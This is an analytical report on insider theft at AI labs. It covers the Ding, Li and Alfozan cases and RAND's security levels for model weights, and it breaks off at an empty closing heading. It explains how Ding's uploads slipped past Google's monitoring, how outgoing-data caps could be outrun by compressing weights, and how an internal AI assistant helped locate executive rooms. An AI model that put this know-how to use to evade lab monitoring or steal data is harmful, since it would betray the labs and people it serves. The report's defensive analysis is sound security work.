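Linwei Ding, a mid-level software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand internal files, many describing the company's AI data centres, while looking for a way to start a new career in China. On 29 January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts each of trade secret theft and economic espionage. It was the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August, but the theft convictions stand.

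The trial documented how an employee with ordinary access took files from a leading AI developer and why nobody stopped him. xAI's 2025 lawsuit against its former engineer Xuechen Li is a useful comparison because Li was leaving for OpenAI, another American company.

### What Ding could reach and what he took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to develop software for the supercomputing data centres where it trains and runs AI models. The job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software and the models they supported, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, which announced the first charges in March 2024. He worked with Nvidia's chips and with Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. His work included clustering, or linking thousands of chips to train a model together, as The Wire China's *The Moonlighter*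 (2026) reports from the trial.

The documents were on Google's internal website, and Ding could open them without administrator rights because engineers in his position used them for their work. Google restricted some material, and Ding was denied access to several documents he tried to open shortly before he left.

The government counted 1,255 files with about 14,000 pages, but treated only 105 as trade secrets. These described the design of Google's chip systems, the software that lets the chips communicate, the software that coordinates thousands of them, and a custom network card. None of the charges concerned model weights. A rival with these documents would still have to build a data centre and train its own model, though it could avoid some of Google's mistakes.

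Ding began uploading files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued until the following spring. He uploaded nearly half of them in the first three months. He had copied text and screenshots from internal documents into notes on his work laptop, and the copies lacked the labels that Google's monitoring software used to recognise confidential material.

### From job hunt to start-up

Ding had been in touch with a recruiter in China since August 2020. The recruiter introduced him to six companies, with little success. One company thought people accustomed to Google's highly developed in-house systems might not adapt well elsewhere.

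In May 2022, the month of the first uploads, Ding had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up. In June, Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month. He was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023, meeting investors for the start-up while still employed by Google.

When the chairman asked Ding whether Google's internal library was confidential, Ding replied that the documents were, but that knowledge was no longer confidential after a person left the job. He was partly right, since engineers may take their general skills to a new employer. A specific trade secret stays protected even if someone has memorised it, but taking a secret from memory is much harder for a company to prove than copying a file.

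Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded a company, Zhisuan. He won a place in a programme run by MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm that trains and funds start-ups. Prosecutors said he faked a reference from a Google vice-president he had never met, using an email account in that man's name. In November he told investors in Beijing that Zhisuan would "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform and adapt it to Chinese conditions.

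Most of his known dealings with the Chinese state date from that autumn. He discussed investment with a state-owned company in Shanghai, listed the state-owned supercomputer maker Sugon as a prospective customer, and applied to a government talent programme. In the application, he said he wanted to help China build world-class computing infrastructure.

### How Google found out

Google's security team first noticed Ding's uploads in early December 2023, more than 18 months after they began. It found 66 files in a personal account, some with information about other employees, and suspected that he was planning to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. The investigator closed the case without discovering the other 14,000 pages or that Ding was in China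 during the call.

Ding had given his badge to an intern, who scanned it so that he appeared to be in the office. Google also had a record of his laptop's internet address, which placed him in China, but nobody compared it with the badge record. The intern testified that she did not know why he was away and that colleagues often scanned badges for one another after Google began requiring office attendance.

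Ding resigned on 26 December. Two days later, someone outside the company told Google about his presentation in Beijing, and the security team suspended his access within about an hour. Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024. Agents searched his home the next morning, one day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft, which is generous. Google's own inquiry had ended with a signed promise, and an outside tip reopened the matter.

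Ding's uploads were hard for Google's security team to find. Google's software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day from company devices, according to testimony reported by The Wire China. Ding uploaded 129 files on the first day, or roughly one in every 46,000 events at that volume. Limits on outgoing data are more useful for protecting weights, which are usually enormous files, than for protecting documents like Ding's, which are small enough that a year's worth would fit easily on a phone.

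### Whether the papers were trade secrets

To convict Ding of theft, the jury had to accept that the documents were trade secrets, meaning that Google had kept the information secret, taken reasonable steps to protect it, and gained value from its secrecy. His lawyers disputed this and said he had made the notes to remember his own work. They presented him as a bad employee who wanted to start a company, which is not a crime.

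Prosecutors had no evidence that Ding forwarded the documents to anyone, or that he opened them after uploading them. Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, thought it "very implausible" that anyone could use the 105 documents to reproduce Google's system or even parts of it.

Ding's own difficulties give some support to Novak's view. One Chinese investment firm turned down the Rongshu project because its plan left too many technical points unexplained. But even an incomplete document can save a competitor months of work, and the law does not require that a thief be able to rebuild the whole system. Ding had also told investors that he could copy Google's technology, which made it hard to argue that the papers were worthless.

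The jury convicted Ding on all counts after deliberating for about three hours. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to overturn the theft verdict, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Chhabria also rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

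### Why the espionage convictions fell

Economic espionage is the theft of a trade secret by someone who intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government or a body acting for one. A private company in China is not such a body merely because it is Chinese. The foreign government need not have ordered the theft, as Chhabria held when he refused to dismiss the charges before trial.

The prosecutors' main problem was that their evidence of Ding's interest in state bodies came mostly from September 2023 onwards, while they told the jury he stole the documents between May 2022 and April 2023. Chhabria said he doubted that Ding's actions that autumn could prove what he had intended in April, at a hearing described in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

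Prosecutors replied that Ding had planned from the start to make his company succeed by working with the Chinese state. They also noted that he downloaded the files to his personal computer in December 2023, when he was already seeking state-owned customers. Chhabria answered that the prosecutors had not presented the download to the jury as a theft. Ding's lawyer said they could have fixed this with "a few sentences" at trial.

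Better drafting might not have saved the charges. In his ruling of 20 August, Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that he meant to give it any trade secrets. The evidence from late 2023 suggested only that he wanted to "make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Even when a founder hopes to sell computing services to a state-owned company, a court may still need proof that he intended the stolen secrets to benefit the state.

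Adams and Brown (2026), two defence lawyers, note in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that even a defendant's ineptitude can weaken proof of such an intention. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, Chhabria had called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". This is little comfort to a lab, because a disorganised engineer with no known government handler still took 14,000 pages, and a trained agent would presumably have been more discreet.

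### The sentence and the sanctions

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. Ding was also fined, but reports differ on the amount. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

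On 19 October the State Department sanctioned the Chinese companies Zhisuan and MiraclePlus, two of MiraclePlus's funds and a related partnership, as China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of January 2023, which covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The act did not require it to show that Ding meant to help the Chinese government.

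The State Department accuses the five of participating in the theft or supporting it. This is in some tension with what prosecutors said at trial, which was that Ding had deceived MiraclePlus by using the false reference and demonstrating Google's technology as his own. An investor can benefit from a theft without knowing about it, but benefiting is a much weaker accusation than taking part.

### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

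xAI sued Li in August 2025. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) includes a claim that he broke the confidentiality agreement he had signed as an employee, and the company accused him of stealing its "entire code base", according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). If that is true, a single engineer could reach all of the company's code, which a competitor with enough chips could put to use much faster than Google's design documents.

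At a hearing on 2 September, Li's lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order, but objected that parts of it might force Li to incriminate himself, since there was also a criminal investigation. Neither the order nor the objection establishes that Li stole anything. There is no public report of criminal charges against him or of a final judgment in xAI's suit.

Judge Rita Lin signed the order the same day. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) gave Li three business days to hand over his devices and online accounts for inspection, return any papers and list every place where he had kept xAI's information. He could not work on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discuss the subject with OpenAI's staff, until xAI confirmed that none of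 its information remained. Lin left open whether Li could refuse some of the demands on grounds of self-incrimination. Her order does not mention his citizenship.

xAI also sued OpenAI for allegedly poaching employees and encouraging them to take secrets. Lin dismissed that case in February 2026 because xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who had left for it at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). She dismissed an amended version in June and did not allow another. Asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, she reasoned, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports.

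That reasoning leaves labs with little protection against former employees using what they remember. A company can ask a court to order copied files deleted, but it can't easily stop a rival from hiring eight people who know how its systems work.

### What a foreign beneficiary changes

In both cases, the company says files ended up in an engineer's personal accounts or on his personal devices. Where the files went affects the possible penalties and the chances of getting the files back.

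| Intended beneficiary | Longest prison term per count | US sanctions on the beneficiary | Recovering the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| American rival | 10 years | Not under the 2023 law | A US court can act against both the employee and the rival |
| Private company abroad | 10 years | Possible | Difficult once the files have left the country |
| Foreign government or a body it controls | 15 years | Possible | Difficult, and the government may itself refuse to cooperate |

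The higher maximum has had little effect so far in these cases. Ding's sentence was shorter than the 18 months that another San Francisco judge gave Anthony Levandowski in 2020 for taking self-driving car secrets from Google when he left for Uber (Fortune, *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google*, 2020). Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they show that taking secrets to a Chinese company does not automatically bring a harsher sentence than taking them to an American one.

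The foreign destination matters most when a company tries to recover its files. Lin could order Li to surrender his devices and keep him away from OpenAI's AI work while xAI checked them. Had Ding caught his flight with the files on his computer, an American judge could have done very little to get them back, and sanctions could have punished a Chinese investor without recovering the files.

An American rival may be better able to use what an employee takes. Some of the chip designs in Ding's case were supposed to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Both companies already design their own chips and run huge data centres, whereas Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-time. A leak to either of them could therefore have been more expensive for Google. The US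 government, however, wants to keep this technology from China even when the first recipient is a tiny company that might never make it work.

### Why there were no export charges

The Commerce Department helped investigate Ding, and its head of export enforcement commented publicly on his arrest. A senior Justice Department official spoke of people who take AI technology "for unlawful export". Yet prosecutors charged Ding only with theft and later with economic espionage, and gave no reason for leaving out export offences.

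Ding's immigration status may be part of the explanation. He was a Chinese citizen in the final stages of getting a green card around 2020, and he had one by the time he was convicted. The exact date he received it is not public. If he already had it in May 2022, the deemed-export rule did not cover him. Otherwise, Google would have been primarily responsible for any missing licence.

A green card does not exempt its holder from export controls when controlled technology leaves the country. Ding was in China for much of the time he was uploading files, and again in December 2023, the month he downloaded them to his own computer. He returned to California late that month, so he may have downloaded them in China. If he opened a controlled chip design there, that could have been an export even if he never shared it.

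To convict Ding under export-control law, prosecutors would have had to show that particular documents were on the control list when he exported them, and that he broke the law wilfully. Much of the material may not have been on the list. The controls on advanced AI chips began in October 2022, after Ding had uploaded nearly 600 files, and the list does not generally cover the knowledge needed to operate large clusters of such chips. Under trade-secret law, prosecutors could charge him over both the chip designs and the cluster software without showing that either was on the list.

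xAI could not have brought export charges against Li, because only the government enforces export law. Moving code from one American company to another is not an export in itself. If Li had shown it to a foreign person at OpenAI, the deemed-export rule might have applied, but ordinary AI code usually needs no licence.

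## The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. They accuse him of targeting conversations in an executive meeting room. His job gave him no access to those conversations, whereas Linwei Ding could open the documents he took from Google because engineers in his position used them for their work.

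Alfozan is presumed innocent, and no jury has heard the evidence. As of early December, prosecutors had not charged him with espionage, theft of trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

### How OpenAI found the device and settled on a suspect

Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025. On about 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in the meeting room, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI concluded that someone had put it there around 28 September.

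OpenAI's security team found the recorder during a routine sweep, according to Forlini's *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* (2026), a Fortune article. The recorder went unnoticed for two days, a short time compared with the 18 months that Ding's uploads went unnoticed at Google. But OpenAI had no camera in the room at the time, so investigators had to work out indirectly who had installed it.

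*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) gives the fullest account of how they did so, drawing on an FBI agent's affidavit. Cameras elsewhere in the office placed Alfozan near the room on ten days in September, including for more than four hours on the 28th. By 5 October there was also a camera in the room, and that afternoon it filmed him looking behind the television.

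The same day, Alfozan left a bag in a printer room. Security staff opened it, found his wallet, his ID and a second recording board, and removed the board. He collected the bag the next day and sent the company a list of items he said were stolen. The list included a credit card, about $500 in cash and a pair of sunglasses, but not the board.

Investigators also cite a chatbot account linked to his wife, who has not been charged. Between 24 and 30 September, someone used it to ask about building, hiding and remotely operating a recorder. Some prompts, dated 27 and 28 September, concerned the device OpenAI later found and included its unique hardware address, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026).

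If that is right, whoever typed those prompts knew about the device before OpenAI did. This is probably the strongest technical evidence in the case, but it does not by itself prove who typed them. Prosecutors say the account shared several identifiers with Alfozan's own account. His lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and said the defence would investigate "who was responsible".

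KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) captions an image from 5 October as showing Alfozan planting the device, but OpenAI had found the device five days earlier. The image is evidence that he came to check on something, and a jury would have to infer anything more.

Nobody has shown that the device recorded a conversation. OpenAI copied the device's memory card, but investigators could not recover or decrypt any of the files, Gioino reports. The charge covers an attempt, so prosecutors may not need a recording to win. FBI agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day.

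### The dispute over Saudi Arabia

Most of what is public about Alfozan's Saudi contacts comes from the bail dispute, in which prosecutors tried to show that he would flee. The table gives each side's position at the first bail hearing. It draws on the Associated Press report by Ortutay and Marcelo (2026), *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*, an earlier version published by ABC News (2026) under the same title, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026).

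| Subject | Prosecutors | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| One-way family tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October | He was "mere days" from absconding | He bought them more than two weeks before the alleged installation, for about two months of paternity leave |
| His wife and son's departure the day after his arrest | A Saudi military official booked and paid for new tickets | His wife has a visa valid until 2033 and is willing to return |
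| Money | He has ample savings and two Saudi bank accounts, and the Saudi consulate offered to help with bail | He would put up almost everything he owns, about $1 million |
| Ties to the United States | He has little reason to stay, and Saudi Arabia has no extradition treaty with the United States | He has lived there for 15 years, studied at MIT and Berkeley, and had a citizenship interview in November |

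The flight booking proves little for either side. If Alfozan booked in September, he did so before the alleged installation, which helps the defence, but after the alleged planning had begun. According to the complaint, he began asking about OpenAI's meeting rooms on 17 August. Still, parents of a new baby might well buy one-way tickets for a two-month stay with no intention of fleeing.

Prosecutors also say he was in frequent contact on WhatsApp throughout 2025 and 2026 with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family. The royal was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia and wrote in May that the country needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan allegedly replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. He also said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested.

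An engineer may lawfully discuss a job abroad, and waiting for stock to vest is an ordinary reason to delay a move. The messages could suggest a motive, since a recruit with inside knowledge might be worth more to the new venture, but prosecutors have not said what Alfozan meant to do with any recordings. The help Saudi officials gave after his arrest is even weaker evidence of what happened in September, because a government can help a citizen in trouble without having been involved in what he did.

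Magistrate Judge Alex Tse at first sided with the prosecutors and ordered Alfozan held without bail on 19 October, finding a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Tse had asked whether the Saudi government would repay Alfozan if he fled and lost his bond.

The defence tried again in November with a motion in which it said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence had wrongly presumed their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

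Tse ordered Alfozan's release on 24 November on a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to pay half, with three long-standing friends guaranteeing the rest, and to wear an ankle monitor. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) quotes Tse as saying there was "no spy story" to discuss at that point. Tse thought the interception charge alone did not justify keeping Alfozan in jail.

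The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, arguing that his Saudi ties gave him as much reason to leave as before. KQED reports that the court set a hearing for 3 December. His lawyer says he is complying with every condition and is not a flight risk, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

### The gap between the charge and the public statements

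Senior officials described the case in much graver terms than the charge did. In the Department of Justice's announcement, FBI Director Kash Patel said Alfozan allegedly tried to record conversations about OpenAI's "super intelligence technology", using the Trump administration's term for AI. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, spoke of protecting American intellectual property from "foreign threats". But the announcement does not accuse any government of involvement.

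The interception charge carries at most five years in prison, a third of the maximum for economic espionage. Ding's acquittal on the economic espionage charge shows how hard it is to prove intent to benefit a foreign state, and messages about a job would not be enough on their own. In an earlier Saudi case at Twitter, FBI agent Wu's *Criminal Complaint* accused three men of acting as foreign agents. Nobody has formally made that allegation against Alfozan.

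Prosecutors have made more accusations since the arrest but have not expanded the charge. By 24 November they were also alleging that Alfozan had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). If they can prove this, the case would look more like Ding's, in which an employee copied material he already had access to.

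This would not necessarily contradict OpenAI, which said in October that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed "model weights, source code, or customer data". A lab has many other confidential files, such as product plans and experimental results.

### What a badge and a search tool can reach

Alfozan worked on a product team, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. That is one of the technical roles with less exposure to sensitive material, and he had no authority to enter the executive room or join meetings there. If the allegations are true, he relied on building access and software that answers questions about the company, both of which labs give to almost all employees.

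The software was an internal "productivity agent", an AI assistant for OpenAI staff. Between 17 August and 16 September, Alfozan allegedly asked it about building addresses, the sizes and calendars of meeting rooms, and where "leadership and exec" met. He also allegedly asked where outside partners usually met with OpenAI and requested a list of the day's meetings in one room.

An engineer looking for a meeting room might ask several of these questions. According to the FBI, the questions led Alfozan to a room where OpenAI's leaders held meetings and briefed government officials and business partners. Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room.

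Without such a tool, an employee would have to search several calendars or ask colleagues, who might wonder why a product engineer wanted to know. An AI assistant can find the answers in seconds without raising that suspicion. It can also record every question, and in this case the record became evidence. Gioino asked OpenAI whether anyone had noticed the questions before the sweep, but the company had not answered when she published.

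Giving the assistant the same permissions as the booking system would stop anyone who cannot reserve an executive room from listing its meetings, and hardly anyone would lose information they need for their work. This would be a better remedy than an alert for every question about meeting rooms, which would mostly flag innocent people.

A recording from that room could be valuable even though it would contain no weights. According to the complaint, meetings there frequently covered proprietary research, product plans, technical progress and dealings with the government. In an hour, executives may discuss results from several teams that do not see each other's work, including results from unreleased models.

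A rival developer would gain most from hearing which research directions the lab had chosen or given up. A foreign government might care more about what OpenAI tells American officials. Much of this information would lose its value within months, whereas stolen weights stay usable for as long as the model is worth running.

Encryption, access permissions and limits on outgoing data help protect files, but they cannot stop someone from recording conversations on a small device that is later carried out of the building. To protect speech, a lab has to rely on locks, cameras and regular sweeps, or on walled-off offices for its most sensitive work. These measures need to cover cleaners, caterers and visitors too, because anyone who can get into a room can leave a recorder there.

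It is unclear how well OpenAI guarded this room. Alfozan allegedly entered it without permission on 5 October, but OpenAI already knew about the device by then and was working with the FBI. The company and the FBI may have wanted whoever had left the device to come back.

### Why export law would not have stopped him

The Department of Justice correctly calls Alfozan a "Saudi National" in its headline, but he has been a permanent resident since September 2020, so he was not a "foreign person" under export law at any point while he worked at OpenAI. The company needed no deemed-export licence to show him its technology, even if the technology was on the control list. A letter like the one that cut foreign persons off from Anthropic's models in June would not have affected his access.

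He was also weeks away from his citizenship interview. If he had become an American citizen before the alleged events, the charge and the harm to OpenAI would have been the same.

The deemed-export rule would have helped little even if Alfozan had been on a work visa. It governs what a company releases to an employee, and OpenAI never chose to let him hear these meetings. A compliance officer reviewing his access would have looked at his team's code and documents, found little or nothing that needed a licence, and had no reason to check a television in another part of the building.

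As in Ding's case, export law could have applied if he had taken the material abroad. But prosecutors would first have had to show that the executives had discussed something on the control list, which generally does not cover business strategy or product plans.

Pernik has urged the public not to draw conclusions from his client's national origin. Prosecutors rely on facts about conduct to connect Alfozan with the device: the questions, the visits to the room and the second recorder. Forlini reports that in 2025, the year he joined OpenAI, Alfozan also became a partner at RAED Ventures, a Saudi venture capital firm. This might have interested OpenAI before the incident. A lab can ask all employees about such outside work, whatever their nationality, and most of the answers will be harmless.

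## Limiting who can reach the weights: RAND's security levels and the labs' practice

Nobody in the Google, xAI or OpenAI cases is accused of taking model weights. A weights file is far bigger than a folder of documents, and most employees can do their jobs without a copy. A lab can therefore restrict access to its weights more tightly than to almost anything else it owns, and it can apply the same limits to every employee, whatever their nationality. The usual terms for discussing such limits come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024).

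### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level for each, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop attackers in the third class and the two weaker ones.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual hackers, capable groups with other priorities |
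| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal hacking groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading cyber powers | Many of the world's intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of targets a major power wants most |

RAND puts disgruntled employees in the third class of attacker, but an employee who works for a foreign intelligence service can draw on the service's money, planning and hacking tools. By RAND's definitions, stopping that employee requires SL4 or SL5, so a lab that meets SL3 may still be unable to do it.

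An intelligence service can recruit employees who are not disloyal. RAND points out that recruiters can hide whom they work for and adapt their story to the target, so an employee who worries that AI is moving too fast may believe they are helping to slow it down. Services also bribe people, threaten them or their relatives, and train candidates before they apply for a job. Threats against relatives may be a particular danger for staff whose families live under an authoritarian government. The other methods also work on citizens. Two of RAND's examples, Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen, were Americans who spied from inside the US government.

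The report's evidence comes mainly from interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, who know the systems but would also be affected by any recommendations, and only two specialised in insider threats. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, most of which attackers had already used against other targets. The experts estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method, and the report gives a rough consensus of their estimates.

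The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers and ordinary hacking, and agreed that insiders are a serious risk. They disagreed about what states can do, and about attacks that academics rarely study, such as bribery and break-ins. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top state operation. The levels are informed judgements about what should work, and RAND did not measure how often a lab at SL3 stops an insider.

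### Few readers, two approvers and secure hardware

Most researchers need to run a model or train it further, and they can do both without reading the weights file. At SL3, RAND wants these researchers to use the weights through software that prevents copying. It suggests that at most 100 people be able to run their own code on the weights with limited output, at most 50 have direct access on an isolated network, and at most 20 be able to make copies. It also suggests that nobody have permanent access.

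Some experts said weights cannot be secure unless a lab cuts the number of authorised people to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Safety researchers who study a model's inner workings would then need new tools or a place on the isolated network, because much of the existing software for this work gives its users the full weights.

Two-person approval means no employee can act alone. RAND calls for at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code, and for several, including a senior executive, to approve each new copy of the weights. At SL4, code changes must also wait at least 24 hours before taking effect, so that someone who has taken over two employees' laptops cannot propose and approve a change overnight. The rule fails if two employees collude, if the second approves without checking the request, or if the system allows another way to reach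 the weights.

Secure hardware is meant to restrict infrastructure engineers, whose administrator rights would otherwise give them access to everything on a machine. In "confidential computing", the weights stay encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, which runs only approved code. An administrator can restart the machine but can't read the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured this approach, although it was not ready for everyday use in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still found gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for some of the protection, and commercial designs are not intended to protect against physical attacks on the hardware.

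RAND also recommends background checks for all employees at SL3 and extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to weights or other sensitive systems. It cites a US Defense Department report that found that, in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This supports training staff to report such behaviour, but it does not show how many honest employees behave the same way, which a lab would need to know before treating the behaviour as a warning.

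### What a limit on outgoing data protects

A lab can also cap how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the cap is 1 megabyte a second, copying them out would take about 23 days, but copying out 10 megabytes of source code would take only ten seconds.

Over twenty-three days, a security team has time to notice a steady transfer at the maximum rate, but only if it is looking. Linwei Ding copied files from Google for much longer before anyone noticed. A thief could also shorten the transfer by shrinking the file. RAND notes that a model can still perform decently when compressed to 4 bits per weight, and that a quarter of some models might be enough to be dangerous. It advises labs to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the whole file. At the same rate, a 200-gigabyte copy would take a little over two days to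 transfer.

RAND's own examples of a cap are much stricter. The table applies them to the same 2-terabyte file.

| Cap on outgoing data | Full weights (2 TB) | Reduced copy (200 GB) | Source code (10 MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 2.3 days | 10 seconds |
| 5 percent of the weights' size a year (an SL4 example) | 20 years | 2 years | About 53 minutes |
| 400 kilobytes an hour (an SL3 example) | About 570 years | About 57 years | 25 hours |

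Even under the strictest cap, someone could copy out the code in about a day. Under any cap, the weights in this example take 200,000 times longer to copy out than the code, because they are that much larger. A lab could lower the cap further, but researchers need to get their own results out. Notes and test results are often smaller than code, so a cap protects them even less. Engineers also write and store most code on other machines, where the cap does not apply.

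Another arrangement RAND suggests would let each approved researcher take out 1 gigabyte a month. At that rate, one researcher would need about 167 years to remove the full weights, and 50 researchers together would need just over three years. But the 10 megabytes of code would take up only a hundredth of one month's allowance. An employee could also fill the allowance with the model's answers, which a rival could use for distillation.

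The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about these caps. Supporters called them an extremely useful safeguard that would barely affect legitimate work, while critics thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Based on the arithmetic, the supporters seem right about a single thief trying to steal a very large file. But RAND warns that the caps may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

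RAND has since applied its method to research know-how in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which lists 44 ways to steal such knowledge. The report says a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to pass some of it on. It calls these insights "far harder to contain" than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

### The draft standard for SL5

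In 2024, RAND wrote that no organisation could yet achieve SL5, and that reaching that level would probably require help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025, wants to give labs the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues published the first draft of the task force's standard in March 2026. They assume an opponent with a thousand skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion.

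Besides weights, the draft protects research, software and the data that go into and come out of a model. Staff would work with all of these on a network that has no outside connections, in shielded rooms modelled on those the US government uses for secret intelligence. The weights would sit in smaller enclosures within that network, where hardware would cap outgoing data and nobody could run a program until someone had tested and signed it.

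This deals with much of the problem that a data cap leaves, because code on such a network cannot be sent out online. The draft also bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from the rooms, which would make it harder to hide a recorder like the one OpenAI found. Neither measure would stop staff from leaving with what they remember.

The draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, depending on how close it comes to the weights and to critical systems.

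| Staff level | Main obligations and permissions |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Standard confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal-record checks, acknowledgement of monitoring |
| 3 | Must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Must also give notice of travel; the lab interviews the employee and their references |
| 5 | Intensive monitoring and restrictions after leaving; may enter the secure rooms without an escort, but never alone |

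Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. RAND suggested screening people with access at SL3 more often, every six months, but the draft puts more emphasis on continuous monitoring between checks. Any operation on the weights requires two people, at least one of them at level 5.

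If OpenAI had put a product engineer at level 3, the rule for that level would have required Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer charged over the recorder, to report the job talks prosecutors allege he had with a Saudi royal. The rule also depends on honest reporting, so it is more useful for protecting an employee who is being recruited than for catching one who has already agreed.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to stop a major nation-state. A lab can collect references and lawfully available records, but it can't search intelligence files. They suggest that labs may need classified contracts, government information or a new law. They also leave open how to screen people who are not US citizens to an equivalent standard, and how much monitoring is feasible in US states with strict privacy rules, such as California, where OpenAI and Anthropic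 have their headquarters.

The draft's acknowledgements list OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security among the contributors, with a disclaimer that being listed does not necessarily mean endorsing the contents. Their help in writing the standard does not commit either company to it. The task force also plans to produce a roadmap, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

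### What the labs claim and concede

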